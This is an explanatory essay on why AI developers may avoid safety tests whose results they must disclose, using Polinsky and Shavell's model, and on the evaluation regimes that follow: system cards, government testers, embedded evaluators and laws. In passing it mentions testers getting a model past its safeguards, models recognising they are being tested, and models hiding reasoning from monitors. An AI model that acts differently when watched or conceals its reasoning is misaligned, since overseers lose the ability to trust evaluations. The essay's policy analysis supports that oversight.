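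A developer that must publish bad results may prefer not to look for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows how this happens in a market where firms can pay to find out how dangerous their products are.

Here is a small example using their model. A product's expected harm to its buyer is either 0 or 8, with equal chances, and the firm can run a test to find out which. With a simple straight-line demand curve, the firm's profit is

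(10 − *h*)<sup>2</sup> / 4

where *h* is the harm that buyers expect. The firm earns 25 if buyers know the product is harmless and 1 if they know it is dangerous. If they know the firm hasn't tested it, they expect a harm of 4, and the firm earns 9.

Suppose the law makes the firm publish any result it has. Testing then leads to a profit of 25 or 1, which averages 13. That is 4 more than the firm earns without testing, so it will pay up to 4 for the test.

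Now suppose the firm may keep its test result private. It will publish a good result and hide a bad one, and buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has a bad result or no result. If half of all firms test, the silent firms are the half that didn't test and the quarter that tested and got a bad result. Their average harm is 5.3, so a silent firm earns about 5.4. A firm that tests earns 25 if the result is good and 5.4 if it is bad, an average of 15.2. That is 9.8 more than it would earn without testing, so it will pay up to 9.8 for the test.

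| Rule | Average profit with a test | Profit without a test | Most the firm will pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm must publish its result | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| The firm may keep quiet | 15.2 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

Firms test more when they can keep quiet about the results, partly because a bad result does them less damage and because buyers are suspicious of silence. In this example, a test is worth 8 to society if everyone learns the result, so a firm that must publish will test too little. But a firm that can keep quiet hides the results people most need to hear. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. In an earlier model, from *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell had favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers because voluntary disclosure gave people too much reason to acquire information.

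AI differs from this market because most of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. Someone paying for a programming assistant may not care much whether it can explain how to make a virus, so bad results are more likely to hurt the company through its own safety policy, regulators or the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Other companies may now worry that a thorough internal investigation will produce evidence for a lawsuit.

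A company can't easily stay ignorant of abilities it sells. It will keep testing how well its models write code, and much of what it learns will also apply to hacking. It has much less commercial reason to pay for an eight-week laboratory trial with hundreds of novices. The incentive not to test is therefore probably strongest in biology, where the existing evidence is weak and it would be terrible to first learn of a danger from an accident.

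### What a duty to test changes

A company that has to run the test can't skip it to avoid a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate.

A duty to test can lead companies to publish voluntarily. Suppose three companies have products with expected harms of 1, 5 and 9, and everyone knows that all three have tested. If they all keep quiet, buyers assume an average of 5. The company with a harm of 1 publishes its result to attract customers. Buyers then assume that the two silent companies average 7, so the one with a harm of 5 publishes too, which reveals that the last company's result is 9. This stops working if some companies may not have tested, because buyers can't tell a company that is withholding a bad result from one that has no result.

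AI companies would publish for this reason only if customers, investors or regulators cared about the results. They would also sometimes have good reason to stay silent, such as keeping details from criminals. But people would at least know that a silent company had a result.

Regulators don't know exactly which tests to require. American manufacturers have to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. They have to test whether a mattress resists a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A rule for AI could go wrong in the same way if it required a biology quiz that every new model passes, or set a token limit that was high enough two years earlier. It would be better to require evidence that more testing effort no longer improves the score, and to let an outside tester choose the method.

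Legal liability can help, depending on the rule. Under *negligence*, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Companies in the model all take enough care to avoid paying, so their incentive to keep quiet stays the same. Under *strict liability*, a company pays however careful it was. It then wants to know how dangerous its product is so it can set a price that covers the harm. Buyers don't mind whether it publishes what it learns, because it will compensate them. But this assumes the company can pay. A pandemic could cost far more than any AI company owns, so strict liability would leave part of the risk with everyone else.

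Confidential reporting is a useful compromise. A company that gives the full result only to a regulator doesn't alert its rivals or frighten its customers, so it loses less from a bad result. It may still fear what the regulator will do, so a duty to report works better with a duty to test.

### System cards and government testers

The most common form of disclosure is the system card, which a company writes and publishes when it launches a model. Anyone can read it, but the company chooses what to include and has usually decided to launch before publishing it.

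Government institutes can test a model before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first such test that the American and British institutes ran together, published in November 2024. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it depended on the companies' cooperation. Its published results also included two OpenAI models for comparison, so both companies could see how their models performed against each other.

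Testing shortly before launch is too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and here Apollo cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026).

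### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company, examine their systems. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the evidence about its models would help malicious people or rivals, so it shows that evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators differ a lot. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe the conditions for Apollo Research at OpenAI.

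| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and OpenAI must know before any substantive talk with staff it hasn't approved |
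| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff tell the evaluators | METR has asked developers to allow private interviews | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but concludes that it doesn't provide that access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

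Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, covers OpenAI's dismissal of three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

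Neither programme has given the public much independent evidence about biology thresholds so far. OpenAI's first assessments cover its models' behaviour and its safeguards. At Anthropic, the nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR has the highest level and doesn't need approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

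The evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with it, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

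Evaluators can make their reports easier to judge by testing specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that a developer state why it thinks its system is safe, and that evaluators then try to verify or disprove each claim. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report this way in 2025. One of the claims was that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. Publishing a claim like this lets the public see what the company is relying on, without teaching anyone how to make a model more capable.

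### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they launch a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must describe their tests but can choose which ones to run, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. The Decoder describes both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported.

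The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring tests. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They don't have to publish all of it, so the Act comes close to combining a duty to test with confidential disclosure.

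By June 2026, Amodei had decided that transparency laws were no longer enough, citing the experience with Claude Mythos Preview. He called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as American regulators inspect aircraft before they fly.

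Such an agency could stop a launch without publishing the model's score or how the testers obtained it. Rivals would still learn from the blocked launch that the company had built a model with dangerous capabilities. If the agency applied the same rule to them, they would also know that building a similar model wouldn't be enough to let them launch it.
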